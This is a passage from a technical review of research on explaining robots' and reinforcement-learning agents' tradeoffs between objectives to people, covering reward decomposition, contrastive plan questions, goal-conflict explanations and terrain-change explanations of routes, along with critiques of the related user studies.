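In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of whether people understand a robot's reward function, the formula that combines its objectives. Participants describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick the features it uses from a list and give them relative weights, choose the best of several trajectories, or demonstrate the best one. Asking for relative weights comes close to asking for exchange rates between objectives, but the proposed scoring uses only which weight in each pair is larger. A participant who answered that the robot would spend 2 minutes to avoid a collision would therefore get the same mark as one who answered 30.

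Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used one measure of order and one of behaviour. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, had already validated both with human participants. The measures are

$$FR=\frac{|W_H\cap W_{GT}|}{|W_H\cup W_{GT}|},\qquad BD=1-\frac{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)-R(\xi^-)}.$$

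For feature ranking ($FR$), $W_{GT}$ is the set of true comparisons between pairs of weights, and $W_H$ is the set the participant believes to be true. For best demonstration ($BD$), $R$ is the agent's true reward, $\xi^*$ is the best possible route, $\xi^-$ is the worst, and $\xi^H$ is the one the participant demonstrates.

The person who thinks a collision counts as 2 minutes gets all three comparisons in the office right, so they get a perfect $FR$ of 1 for knowing the robot's priorities. But if they demonstrate route B, which has the highest weighted cost of the original four, their $BD$ is 0, the lowest possible score for using those priorities.

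Sanneman and colleagues tested explanations that group similar things to make a reward function easier to understand. In one experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1, and participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into one to eight regions. Some maps followed the true rewards closely, while others grouped squares by row or column. Participants then ranked features by importance and drew the best route between two squares. The researchers excluded six of the 51 people who completed the survey.

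People did worse with maps that represented the rewards less accurately. On a grid with random rewards, the map's error had a rank correlation of −0.83 with the ranking score and −0.68 with the route score. On a grid where rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.63. Much of the ranking result follows from the design, because people can't tell which of two squares is worth more when both are in the same region of the map.

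In another experiment, 47 people saw explanations of a reward that depended on how blue a sample was, then planned a route to collect samples. Their ranking scores again fell as the explanations became less accurate, but their route scores showed no significant relationship to accuracy. Explanations that helped people rank the rewards therefore did not reliably help them act on that ranking. The researchers suspect that the pictures were too complicated. Neither task involved separate objectives such as time and safety, so participants never had to judge how much of one the agent would give up for another.

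In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah found that giving people the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex reward functions. People understood less and reported more workload as the number of features grew. Of the other methods, abstractions that combine features supported understanding best, and in complex settings they also reduced workload. These results make it more plausible that the robot's cost profile would have helped participants in the 2020 experiment, although three prices are much easier to take in than a long list.

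### Splitting an action's expected reward by objective

Many robots and game-playing programs learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Such an agent may have no explicit plan to compare with another. Instead, it learns a Q-value for each action in each state, which is the total future reward it expects if it takes that action and then continues as usual. Reward decomposition keeps a separate Q-value for each kind of reward:

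$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but people can now see what the total consists of. Suppose that the office robot is at a junction where turning left leads to route A and going straight on leads to route B. With costs written as negative rewards, the decomposition is:

| Action | Time | Collisions | Intrusiveness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
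| Turn left | −10 | −6 | −1.5 | −17.5 |
| Go straight on | −5 | −18 | −1.5 | −24.5 |

Researchers usually draw these numbers as bars, which show that going straight on is 5 points better for time and 12 points worse for collisions. A tradeoff explanation would instead give the physical amounts, five minutes saved and 0.4 expected collisions added, without the weights. Each bar combines an amount with its weight, so a reader can't work out either from the bars alone. Someone who had both explanations could divide 12 by 0.4 to learn that the robot counts a collision as 30 points, and 5 by 5 to learn that it counts a minute as one.

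The bars also compare single actions, and each bar assumes that the robot makes its own choices afterwards. Suppose that the 4-minute route F also begins by going straight on. The bars for that action would still describe route B, because the robot prefers B's total of 24.5 to F's 25.0. A person thinking of F would see the right first step but the consequences of B. If turning round added little to the total, the bars might describe going forward a few metres and coming back to route A. Comparing whole plans fixes every later choice too, so the listener knows which route the figures describe.

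On the other hand, a person can look at the bars at many moments and see how the agent weighs its options at each one. That may reveal more about its priorities than a few rejected routes between the same two points.

### Asking for the order of priorities

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) came closest to asking people directly what an agent's priorities are. Participants saw moments from an agent's behaviour and then, for each pair of reward types, said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent between them. After screening, 127 people judged four agents that drove on a simulated motorway, and 159 judged three that played Pacman.

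The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions. Half saw reward bars and half did not. Within each half, some saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks states where the choice of action matters most, and others saw randomly sampled moments. Participants without reward bars watched short videos, while those with bars saw still images.

Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both settings. Among people who didn't see the bars, HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pacman but not on the motorway. Adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall. People who saw the bars were right more often but no more confident. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the 2020 experiment too.

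People found it hard to tell which priority mattered more to an agent when the two were close in weight, even with help. For example, one motorway agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows the share of people who correctly identified which of the two it preferred. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%.

| What participants saw | Correct | 95% interval |
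|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with reward bars | 55% | 41–69% |
| Random moments with reward bars | 44% | 34–54% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 10–42% |
| Random videos | 18% | 3–33% |

Participants only had to say which reward was larger. If about half of those with bars got that wrong, it seems unlikely that many could have said that one reward was 1.6 times the other.

The Pacman results need more care because an agent's "preference" there can differ from the weight on a single event. One agent received 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost, with no further weighting. But the maze contains so many ordinary pills that the agent spent most of its effort on them, and the researchers' answer key listed ordinary pills as its preference. A participant could therefore answer correctly while wrongly believing that one ordinary pill earned the agent more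 points than one ghost.

Septon and colleagues worked out the Pacman agents' preferences by watching several games along with the Q-values, which the bars also display. People who saw the bars therefore had much of the evidence behind the answer key. Their advantage shows that they could read the bars, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the agent's trade-offs. In the motorway task, the order in the answer key matched the rewards the researchers had set, so the result there is better evidence that people learned the agents' priorities.

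### Predicting what the agent will do next

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, tested people's predictions as well as their descriptions. The 124 participants were Oregon State University students who did not study computer science and had not taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple war game in which a tank must attack one of four objects each turn. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when its own side was damaged.

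One group saw reward bars for six kinds of reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

The researchers scored these descriptions against four ideas, including that the agent maximises its score and attacks enemies rather than friends. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005), and people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). People who saw the bars also reported more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation.

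The predictions were much less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved as it went along. In four of the 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to help. In four others, every group did no better than the 25% expected from guessing. In three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Some of those with both had tried to consider everything they had seen, while simpler reasoning led to the right answer.

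The bars did seem to help with one unusual priority. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy left, even when the tank threatened a friendly city. At all three decisions involving enemy tanks, both groups with bars predicted better than both groups without them, but at two of the three, the groups with bars did no better than guessing. One participant reasoned that destroying an enemy base would earn more points than destroying a tank. None of the six kinds of reward was for damaging tanks, which may have made the priority easier to notice. This is the study's best evidence that people can learn a priority from an explanation and apply it to a new case, but it rests on a few decisions that the researchers chose after seeing the results.

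The bars also showed an error in the agent's estimates. During training, the agent sometimes attacked at random and hit its own side, and those penalties became part of its Q-values. After training, it still predicted that attacking enemies would damage friends, although it now damaged friends only when it had no other target. Only eight participants noticed this error, and all of them had seen the bars. Reward bars show an agent's predictions, so a person who uses them to infer priorities may mistake an inaccurate prediction for a sign that the agent gives high priority to avoiding an outcome.

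A participant who predicts wrongly may have misjudged how the agent weighs damage to friends against damage to enemies, or may have known that but failed to foresee the results of each attack. Anderson and colleagues didn't ask participants for the agent's exchange rate between the two kinds of damage, so their data can't distinguish these errors.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work supports the idea that people can see an agent's reward function and still not know how the agent will behave. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to identify reward functions that would improve an agent's policy. When they saw only the functions, they succeeded 65% of the time, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. The success rate rose to 93% when they also saw a score measuring a function's alignment, and to 95% when they saw both the score and a visual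 display. This task requires people to predict the effects of weights they already know, so it doesn't test whether they can infer weights from behaviour.

Other studies test the reverse, how well a robot learns a person's priorities. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot names a feature it is unsure about, and the main hypothesis is about the reward it then learns from people's demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead has people choose between pairs of trajectories. Participants heard the robot's four objectives, such as keeping a mug upright and staying away from a laptop, and saw three trajectories that followed the correct reward. They then answered ten questions for each of two tasks, with or without explanations of what the robot needed to learn.

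The reward the robot learned in that study depends partly on whether participants grasped the correct priorities from the three examples and partly on which questions the robot asked, so it doesn't isolate what people knew. Participants rated how well they understood the purpose of the questions, but not how well they understood the robot's weights. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) examines whether people can tell that their feedback has improved an agent, which they could do without knowing how it trades off its objectives. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024) concerns teaching people a reward function through demonstrations.

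As of October 2026, nobody appears to have shown people whole-plan foils and then asked them for the robot's exchange rates. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by showing participants the office robot's reasons for rejecting routes B, C and D, then asking how many minutes it would accept to avoid a collision. The explanations establish only that the answer lies between 12.5 and 60 minutes, so the researchers should ask for a range.

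They could also ask what the robot would do in a new building, with the minutes and collisions for each route already worked out. That would avoid the difficulty in Anderson and colleagues' game, where participants had to forecast the consequences themselves. Each question could offer a faster route with 0.1 more expected collisions and the same intrusiveness:

| Time saved | Minutes saved per extra collision | Robot takes the faster route? | Do the three foils settle it? |
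|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10 | No | Yes |
| 4 minutes | 40 | Yes | No |
| 8 minutes | 80 | Yes | Yes |

Wrong answers to the 1-minute and 8-minute questions would mean that people had missed something the explanations implied, whereas wrong answers to the 4-minute question would be due to the choice of foils. The researchers would also need a group that saw no explanations and a robot with unusual priorities, because people who assume that a robot shares their own priorities will often predict a sensible robot correctly.

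## Alternatives named by the user

In the office example, the robot compares route A with B, C and D but never mentions route F, which would suit a user who gives collisions less weight than the robot does. If the robot took questions, that user could ask about F. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, by Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, describes a system they built to take such questions. The system makes the user's suggestion a requirement, plans again, and shows the new plan beside the old one.

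### What people ask about a plan

To find out which questions the system should accept, Krarup and colleagues recruited 15 people from outside the field of planning. The participants watched animations of three plans: a family crossing a river by boat; trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages; and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They wrote down every question they had. They could ask anything about the first animation, but only about decisions or actions in the other two plans.

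They asked 168 questions, and 157 of them were why-questions. The restriction probably made little difference, since 65 of the 67 questions about the first animation were also why-questions. The researchers sorted the questions into types:

| Question | Number asked |
|---|---|
| Why is action A used? | 75 |
| Why is A used rather than B? | 35 |
| Why is A not used? | 17 |
| Why does A come before B rather than after it, or the reverse? | 10 |
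| Why is A used outside a certain time window? | 6 |
| Why is A used at this time rather than earlier or later? | 6 |
| Why is A not used within a certain time window? | 2 |
| Anything else | 17 |

Krarup and colleagues count the first seven types as contrastive, and these make up 90% of the questions. But they get this figure by reading "why did the robot do A?" as "why A rather than not A?", which gives little information about what the person expected instead. People named another action that should have replaced A in only 35 questions, about one in five. If a system relies on users to name a foil, they will therefore often name only the action they object to, and the planner will have to supply the rest of the alternative.

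None of these types of question is about an amount, such as the total time or the risk, perhaps because the participants were watching actions on a screen. The study doesn't show what people would ask if they could see how a plan performs on each objective.

### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues illustrate their system with a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between six shelves. One pallet has to go from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and another from shelf 6 to shelf 1. A robot must prepare a shelf before either robot can put a pallet on it, and a robot can't prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet. The robots can't be at the same shelf at once. In the original plan, which takes 20 minutes, Tom prepares both shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. Tom passes shelf 6 early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't pick up the pallet there.

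The user builds the question from menus, choosing a type of question and then the action it is about. The system turns the question into a constraint, in this case that Tom must load the second pallet at shelf 6 at some point. As Krarup and colleagues explain, it adds a new fact to the planning problem, "Tom has loaded the second pallet at shelf 6", which only that action can make true. It then adds this fact to the goal, so any plan that reaches the goal must include the action. For a question about a time window, the system adds a fact that is true only between the two times and makes the action depend on it. The planner needs no changes, because it receives another planning problem. Once the planner finds a plan, the system checks that the plan also works in the original problem.

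In the new plan, Tom prepares both shelves, goes back to shelf 6 and takes the second pallet to shelf 1. The job now takes 23.5 minutes. The system shows the two plans side by side with their costs and colours the actions it added, removed or rescheduled. The user can see that their suggestion would take 3.5 minutes longer, but has to work out the reason from the two lists of actions. Jerry reaches shelf 5 with the first pallet after 8 minutes, then waits there for 11 minutes while Tom fetches the second pallet from shelf 6.

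The planner can also include the user's suggested action without making any use of it. If a user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner has Tom prepare it and then carry on much as before, in a plan that takes 23 minutes. The user may not consider this a fair test of their idea. Krarup and colleagues therefore describe a stricter version, in which the suggested action must contribute to a goal. Tom now puts the first pallet on shelf 4, picks it up again and carries it on to shelf 6, and the job takes 29 minutes. Preparing shelf 4 technically contributes to the delivery, but the user is unlikely to have had this in mind. The researchers hope to guarantee in future that plans contain no unnecessary actions, which would rule out this detour.

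If the first answer isn't what the user had in mind, they can add another constraint or go back to an earlier version of the problem. Suppose routes B and F in the office both begin by going straight on at a junction. A user thinking of F asks why the robot didn't go straight on, and the planner returns B because B has a lower total than F under the robot's weights. If the user then adds that the robot must not pass through any semi-private rooms, the planner returns F. When a user names only one action, the robot's weights therefore determine the rest of the foil.

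### Unanswered questions and better plans

Krarup and colleagues tested the system with 840 randomly generated questions about 12 problems from planning competitions. The problems involved scheduling a space station's crew, stacking crates and running lifts. The planner had three minutes for each question, or six for one hard problem, and failed to find a plan for 86 questions. When it did find a plan, the median planning time added by the constraint was under four seconds for every problem.

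The planner failed more often on questions about why an action is used, the type people had asked most. It found no plan for 30 of these 120 questions. Twenty of the failures came from two small space-station problems, where it couldn't answer any questions of this type. One of those plans has only 12 actions, so perhaps the crew needs all of them. If so, "The job is impossible without this action" would be an excellent explanation, but the planner ran out of time before it could prove this, so the system can only report that it found no plan.

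In another test, the researchers added up to 12 random constraints, one at a time, to each of 30 problems. With all 12 constraints, the planner still solved 20 of the problems within five minutes, and it had failed on only three by the fifth constraint. The test was somewhat easier than real use because the researchers discarded questions that provably had no solution. They also left out questions of the form "why A rather than B?", which the system answers by keeping the plan fixed up to the disputed action, making the remaining problem smaller.

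Some random questions led to better plans than the original. The largest improvement shortened a crate-stacking plan from 256 time units to 171. This can happen because the planner doesn't search every possibility, and a constraint may steer it away from an unpromising part of the search. Krarup and colleagues say the system should then acknowledge that the user's alternative appears to be better.

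These improvements also matter to anyone trying to infer a robot's weights. We can infer from the robot's choice of route A over B that it counts a collision as at least 12.5 minutes, but only if A really has the lower total. If the planner never found route B, we can't infer from its choice of A how it would weigh B's extra collisions. The listener can rely on the 12.5-minute minimum once the robot has compared the two totals and kept its own plan.

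A planner that misses good plans can also make the user's suggestion look worse than it is. In another warehouse example, a user asks why Tom prepares shelf 1 at minute 8 rather than at minute 16 or later. The new plan takes 27.5 minutes, 7.5 longer than the original, but in it Tom doesn't prepare the shelf until minute 17. If he started at minute 16, the rest of the work could also happen a minute earlier, so the user's suggestion need not add more than 6.5 minutes.

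Krarup and colleagues also had 20 volunteers use the system to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the differences and costs highlighted, while the other half saw only the two plans side by side. The median satisfaction rating was 3 out of 5 without highlighting and 4 with it, which the researchers interpret as "somewhat agree". Their reported p-value of about one in ten million is far too small for a t-test on 20 people with a t-value of 5.57, so they probably treated each person's several ratings as independent.

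Both groups could ask about alternatives, so the study tests the effect of the highlighting rather than the benefit of letting users name an alternative. It also measured satisfaction, which differs from understanding. Some participants wanted to know the logic behind the robots' choices, and one would have preferred the explanation as a sentence.

### Asking for an amount

Krarup and colleagues point out that users of their system can't directly ask a question such as "why did this take so long?". They have to approach it through a series of questions about individual actions. Sukkerd and colleagues' search for a foil suits this kind of question better because it already caps one objective, and they suggested that a user's question could set the cap. If a user in the office asks why the robot can't arrive within six minutes, the cap is six minutes and the search returns route B.

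This means the designer doesn't have to guess how large an improvement users would care about. It can also reveal routes that the robot would never have mentioned. If the user asks for at most four minutes, only route F qualifies. A user who considers a collision as bad as 14 minutes of delay would then discover the route that suits them best.

Users could also learn more about the robot's weights by asking questions. Suppose the office also has the two near-ties from before, which narrow the rate for a collision to between 25 and 37.5 minutes. The robot will describe both if the user asks why it doesn't arrive within eight minutes, and then why it doesn't keep expected collisions down to 0.12.

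But the user would have to choose these amounts without knowing where the near-ties are. If they ask for three minutes, they learn that no route through the building is that fast, whatever the robot's priorities, but they learn nothing about the weights.

### What every alternative must give up

A second plan may differ from the first in ways that have nothing to do with the user's question. For example, when the user asks for Tom to prepare shelf 1 later, the new plan also has Jerry prepare shelf 3, where nobody will put a pallet. The system highlights this as a new action, and a user could easily mistake it for a consequence of their suggestion.

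Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, had already raised this objection to answering questions with a single alternative plan. They propose telling the user what all plans with the requested property have in common. For example, a planner might reply that achieving one goal would always mean giving up another or using more than 100 units of energy.

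They apply this to problems where the planner can't achieve every goal. In their example, two trucks have to deliver three packages, but one truck has no fuel and the other has only 13 units. If a user asks why the plan doesn't deliver the first package, the answer is that every plan that delivers it leaves at least one of the others undelivered. With 16 units of fuel, a plan could deliver all three.

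The system finds such conflicts by looking for the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together. It can start by using the planner to check whether all three deliveries are possible together. They are not, so it checks each pair. Every pair is possible, so the search ends after four calls to the planner, and the only conflict is between all three deliveries. In the worst case, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of goals. A specific question reduces the work, because the system can make the requested goal compulsory and search only among the others. In experiments by Eifler and colleagues, answering one question took significantly less computation than finding every conflict.

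Establishing each conflict requires proof that no plan exists. The planner in Krarup and colleagues' experiments often couldn't have provided this proof, since it sometimes stopped without determining whether a plan existed. When the planner does find a second plan, that plan proves that the user's suggestion is possible.

Suppose a user asks for a route that takes at most five minutes in the office with route F. Both B and F qualify. If the robot described only F and said that it disturbs nobody, the user might conclude that the fast routes avoid semi-private rooms, although B passes through three of them. Under Eifler and colleagues' approach, the robot would instead tell the user that every route within five minutes has at least 0.6 expected collisions. It would leave out intrusiveness, because the fast routes differ in how intrusive they are.

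However, users can't infer the robot's weights from this answer, because every route within five minutes would have at least 0.6 expected collisions even if the robot gave collisions no weight. Eifler and colleagues leave weights out on purpose because they assume that users' preferences are hard to specify in advance. Users can learn from the answer which trade-offs are possible and decide which they prefer, without asking for something impossible, such as a five-minute route with 0.3 expected collisions.

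The user learns more about the robot from a single alternative plan than from the general statement about fast routes, because the robot's rejection of the plan sets a limit on the exchange rate. The general statement gives the lowest number of collisions but not the intrusiveness of the route that achieves it, so it sets no such limit. It also doesn't give the user a complete route that they could tell the robot to take.

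### Conflicts under uncertainty

When the outcome of an action is uncertain, a policy may achieve a goal only some of the time. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) therefore extends the approach to two kinds of policy property, achieving something with at least a certain probability and keeping expected cost below a cap. Sukkerd and colleagues use the same kind of cap to find foils.

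In their example, an aircraft flies across a small grid to an airport. Each move takes one unit of time and has a one-in-five chance of pushing the aircraft off course to the left. The user would like to avoid both a thunderstorm and an area with heavy traffic. The fastest policy takes 2.45 units on average, but a user who accepts a longer flight can have a better chance of avoiding the storm:

| Cap on expected travel time | Highest possible chance of avoiding the storm |
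|---|---|
| 3 units | 0% |
| 5 units | 75.2% |
| No cap | About 78% |

Avoiding the storm also conflicts with avoiding the traffic. The policy with the best chance of avoiding the storm has only a 17% chance of avoiding the traffic. Another policy raises that to 36% and still has a 75% chance of avoiding the storm. But if the user insists on more than a 36% chance of avoiding the traffic, no policy that meets this demand has any chance of avoiding the storm. From answers like these, a user can see how far they would have to relax each demand and what they would gain.

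Steinmetz and colleagues prove that these answers can be harder to compute than a policy. The basic step is to decide whether any policy has all the properties in a given set. Like Sukkerd and colleagues, they don't allow policies that choose actions at random. With one property, the problem is EXP-complete, as is ordinary planning under uncertainty, so an algorithm can solve it in time that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. With two or more properties, it is NEXP-complete. An algorithm can check a proposed policy in exponential time, but nobody knows a general way to find one in exponential time.

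Adding properties doesn't make the problem harder in this sense when outcomes are certain. If they are uncertain, allowing random choices would keep the problem in the easier class. Sukkerd and colleagues' search must also meet two requirements at once, a value below the cap and the lowest possible total, so it probably becomes just as hard in the worst case.

Steinmetz and colleagues tried several methods on 1,047 test problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The most successful method, which uses a mixed-integer program similar to Sukkerd and colleagues', produced explanations for 497. An ordinary planner that only had to maximise the chance of reaching the original goal solved 921. Allowing random choices raised the number of explanations to only 609, so most of the difficulty seems to come from handling several properties at once.

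One set of test problems came from a company that stores incoming components in racks until its production lines need them. The company wants to supply every line while using few racks and moving few components between them, but it doesn't know which component a line will request next. The same method explained the conflicts between these aims in 50 of 90 cases.

According to Steinmetz and colleagues, a 2022 user study by Eifler and others found that these explanations were particularly good at helping people understand the space of possible solutions. This supports using them to show people their options, which is different from teaching people what the planner would choose.

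Steinmetz and colleagues also tried a method that does most of its computation before the user asks anything. It lists every combination of values that some policy achieves and no other policy beats, known as the Pareto front. This was usually slower overall, and it didn't finish on any of 75 search-and-rescue problems. But once the list is ready, the system can answer each question in a fraction of a second, which could help a user who asks many. The method also finds a policy for every combination on the list, so a robot could answer the same question both by saying what every alternative must give up and by describing one that the user could choose.

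## Explaining a route by what would have to change

The robot could also explain why it didn't take route B by saying what would have to change in the building. Suppose that B's 0.6 expected collisions come from six cluttered stretches of corridor, each with a one in ten chance of a collision, and that route A avoids all six. Clearing a stretch lowers B's weighted total of 24.5 by 3. With two stretches clear, B's total is 18.5, still worse than A's 17.5, but with three clear it drops to 15.5 and B wins. The robot could therefore say, "I would take your route if three of its cluttered stretches were clear." The switching points described earlier come from changing the weights on a fixed map, while this explanation changes only the map.

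*Explaining Path Plan Optimality* (Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni, 2021) presents a system that explains routes this way. The user draws the route they expected, and the system finds the fewest terrain labels that would have to change to make that route the best. It works on navigation meshes, which divide the ground into polygons that a robot or a computer-game character can cross. Each polygon has a terrain label, which sets the cost per metre of crossing it. In most of the tests, easy ground cost 1 per metre and hard ground, such as stairs, cost 8.

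### Turning the shortest-path problem around

An ordinary shortest-path problem starts with the costs and asks for the cheapest route. The inverse problem starts with a route and asks how little the costs could change to make it the cheapest. If $w_j$ is the present cost of edge $j$, $w'_j$ is its new cost and $p'$ is the user's route, the problem is

$$\min_{w' \ge 0} \sum_j |w'_j - w_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j \in p'} w'_j \le \sum_{j \in p} w'_j \ \text{ for every route } p \text{ from start to goal.}$$

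A small invented example has three separate routes between two buildings:

| Route | Ground | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Terrace (the robot's choice) | 20 m easy | 20 |
| Stairs (the user's choice) | 6 m easy, 4 m hard | 6 + 32 = 38 |
| Ramp | 24 m easy | 24 |

If costs can take any value, reducing the cost of the stairs from 32 to 14 closes the gap of 18 and makes the user's route tie with the terrace at 20. No smaller total change would do this. This version of the problem is a linear program. But 14 for 4 metres is 3.5 per metre, and no terrain on the map has that cost. Each piece of ground is either easy or hard, so the system has to make a yes-or-no choice for each one. That makes the problem a mixed-integer program, like Sukkerd and colleagues' search for foils.

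A real map also has too many routes to write a constraint for each. Brandão and colleagues therefore start with a constraint for only one competing route, the robot's own. In the example, either of two changes would make the user's route cost less than the terrace route. Making the stairs easy cuts the cost of the user's route to 10, and making the terrace hard raises the cost of the terrace route to 160.

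Suppose the solver makes the terrace hard ground. The method then runs an ordinary shortest-path search on the changed map and finds that the ramp has a lower total than the user's route, 24 against 38. It adds the ramp to the competing routes and solves the problem again. Making the stairs easy is now the only single change that works, and another search confirms that no route has a lower total than the user's. The explanation is that the robot avoids the user's route because the stairs are hard ground.

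Sometimes no relabelling can make a route the best. With costs of 1 and 8, for example, this is true of any route more than eight times as long as the shortest one. The system can then suggest a similar route that relabelling could make the best, ask whether the user meant that one, and explain it instead.

Model reconciliation, the approach of Chakraborti and colleagues, corrects the person's model, whereas this method alters the robot's. The person may already know about the stairs, but they learn from the explanation that the stairs determined the robot's choice of route.

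### What the changed map reveals about the weights

A listener can use the answer about clearing three stretches of corridor to estimate the robot's exchange rate between minutes and collisions. With two stretches clear, route B would save 5 minutes and add 0.2 expected collisions, and the robot would still reject it, so a collision must count for at least 25 minutes. With three clear, B would still save 5 minutes but add only 0.1 expected collisions, and the robot would take it, so a collision can count for at most 50 minutes.

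The three foils in the original office gave a wider range, from 12.5 to 60 minutes. This answer gives a narrower range with one foil because it describes two imaginary buildings in which the robot would only just reject or accept route B, near-ties that the real building doesn't have.

To do this arithmetic, the listener needs to know not only the list of stretches but also the minutes saved, the collisions each stretch adds, and that the robot looked for the smallest change. Some changes also tell the listener nothing new. In the example with the stairs, the robot's choice of the terrace already shows that hard ground costs at least 3.5 per metre. Hearing that the user's route would win if the stairs were easy adds nothing, because that would be true whatever the cost of hard ground.

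### Speed on a campus map

Brandão and colleagues tested their methods on a model of a university campus in Barcelona with several buildings, outdoor platforms and stairs. The graph had 4,935 nodes and 6,056 edges. They compared the incremental method with one large program that covers every edge from the start. They also adapted the search from model reconciliation, which tries changes to the map one after another, and gave it a fast route planner in place of a general one. These are the times for four of their ten problems:

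| Labels changed | Incremental method | One large program | Search through changed maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 s | 77 s | 0.2 s |
| 6 | 0.5 s | 68 s | 55 s |
| 14 | 0.5 s | 82 s | 2,950 s |
| 37 | 1.6 s | 84 s | over 3,600 s |

The search is fastest when only two labels have to change, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the explanation. The large program takes over a minute even for short explanations because it has 3,814 integer variables and 33,707 constraints. The incremental method never took more than four rounds. At best, it was about 175 times as fast as the large program and 5,900 times as fast as the search.

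The number of changed labels is a poor measure of how complicated an explanation is for a person. One explanation changed 14 polygons, but they made up only two staircases, and a finer mesh would have raised the count without changing the explanation. Several explanations may also have the same length. For the question that needed 37 changes, Brandão and colleagues found 22 different sets of 37. Unless the system shows them all, the solver's internal workings determine which one the user sees.

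### The comparison with "cost-based" explanations

Brandão and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people by giving an online questionnaire to 19 participants with more than a year's experience using or developing planning algorithms. Each question showed a coloured map and two paths with the same start and goal, and participants guessed which path was faster. They knew that each colour stood for a different speed but had to guess the speeds.

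After each guess, participants saw the right answer and an explanation. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how satisfied they were with the explanation and how confident they were that they could change the map to get the behaviour they wanted. Each participant answered six questions on one map with one kind of explanation, then six on a different map with a different kind.

| Explanation | Participants | Median confidence in changing the map | Median share of correct guesses |
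|---|---|---|---|
| Total travel time of each path | 13 | 3 | 0.65 |
| One smallest set of terrain changes | 13 | 6 | 0.80 |
| Every smallest set of terrain changes | 12 | 5.5 | 0.65 |

Median satisfaction was lowest for travel times and highest for the full list of terrain changes, although the two kinds of terrain explanation had similar means. But the full list did no better than travel times at helping people guess. Brandão and colleagues suspect the list overwhelmed participants, who saw up to 27 alternative explanations for one question.

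The guessing task is the most useful part of the study, because participants had to infer hidden costs and apply them to new routes, as a listener would have to do with a robot's weights. But the evidence is weak. With six questions per map, the difference between 0.65 and 0.80 is about one correct answer, participants made their first guess on each map before seeing any explanation of it, and Brandão and colleagues report no significance tests. The higher confidence in changing the map is also less impressive because the terrain explanations, unlike the travel times, listed changes that would work.

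The study does not count against tradeoff explanations, even though Brandão and colleagues call the baseline explanations in the first row "cost-based". Those explanations gave only totals, such as 30 seconds for one path and 35 for the other. Travel time was the only objective, so participants never saw a gain on one objective set against a loss on another. The explanations also left out how much of each path's time came from each kind of ground, information that might have helped participants with the guessing task.

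In principle, people could learn more from the totals alone than from the terrain changes. Suppose the totals in the stairs example are in seconds, and someone is told that the terrace takes 20 and the user's route 38. By measuring both routes on the map, they could work out that easy ground takes 1 second per metre, which leaves 32 seconds for the 4 metres of stairs, or 8 seconds per metre. If the terrain explanation really did help people guess better, it may have done so by showing them which ground mattered without their having to do this calculation.

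### When the map is not the reason

*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to robots that have to move an arm as well as drive. For these robots, an explanation may involve changing the planner's constraints or settings instead of the map. In one simulation, a robot couldn't reach a water tap. The system's explanation was that it could do so without a limit on its speed and with the target 0.15 metres away.

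In another simulation, the explanation for why the robot hadn't gone round the left side of a table was that the planner would have found that path with 30 seconds to search instead of 10. We can't infer anything about a robot's priorities from its not taking a path that its planner never found.

The same paper suggests that a useful cost-based explanation may need to show what contributes to the difference in cost, not just the total, and cites Sukkerd and colleagues' 2018 work on explaining tradeoffs. Yet the cost explanation in its own experiment was only that the robot's trajectory had a lower cost than a feasible version of the user's.

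The 29 experienced roboticists gave this explanation a median satisfaction rating of 6 out of 7, the same as the other three explanations. They gave the planners they normally used a median of 4 for explaining failures. This suggests experts can be satisfied with an explanation that includes almost nothing about why one trajectory has a higher cost. The study didn't test whether they understood the planner any better.

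### Closed roads and slow traffic

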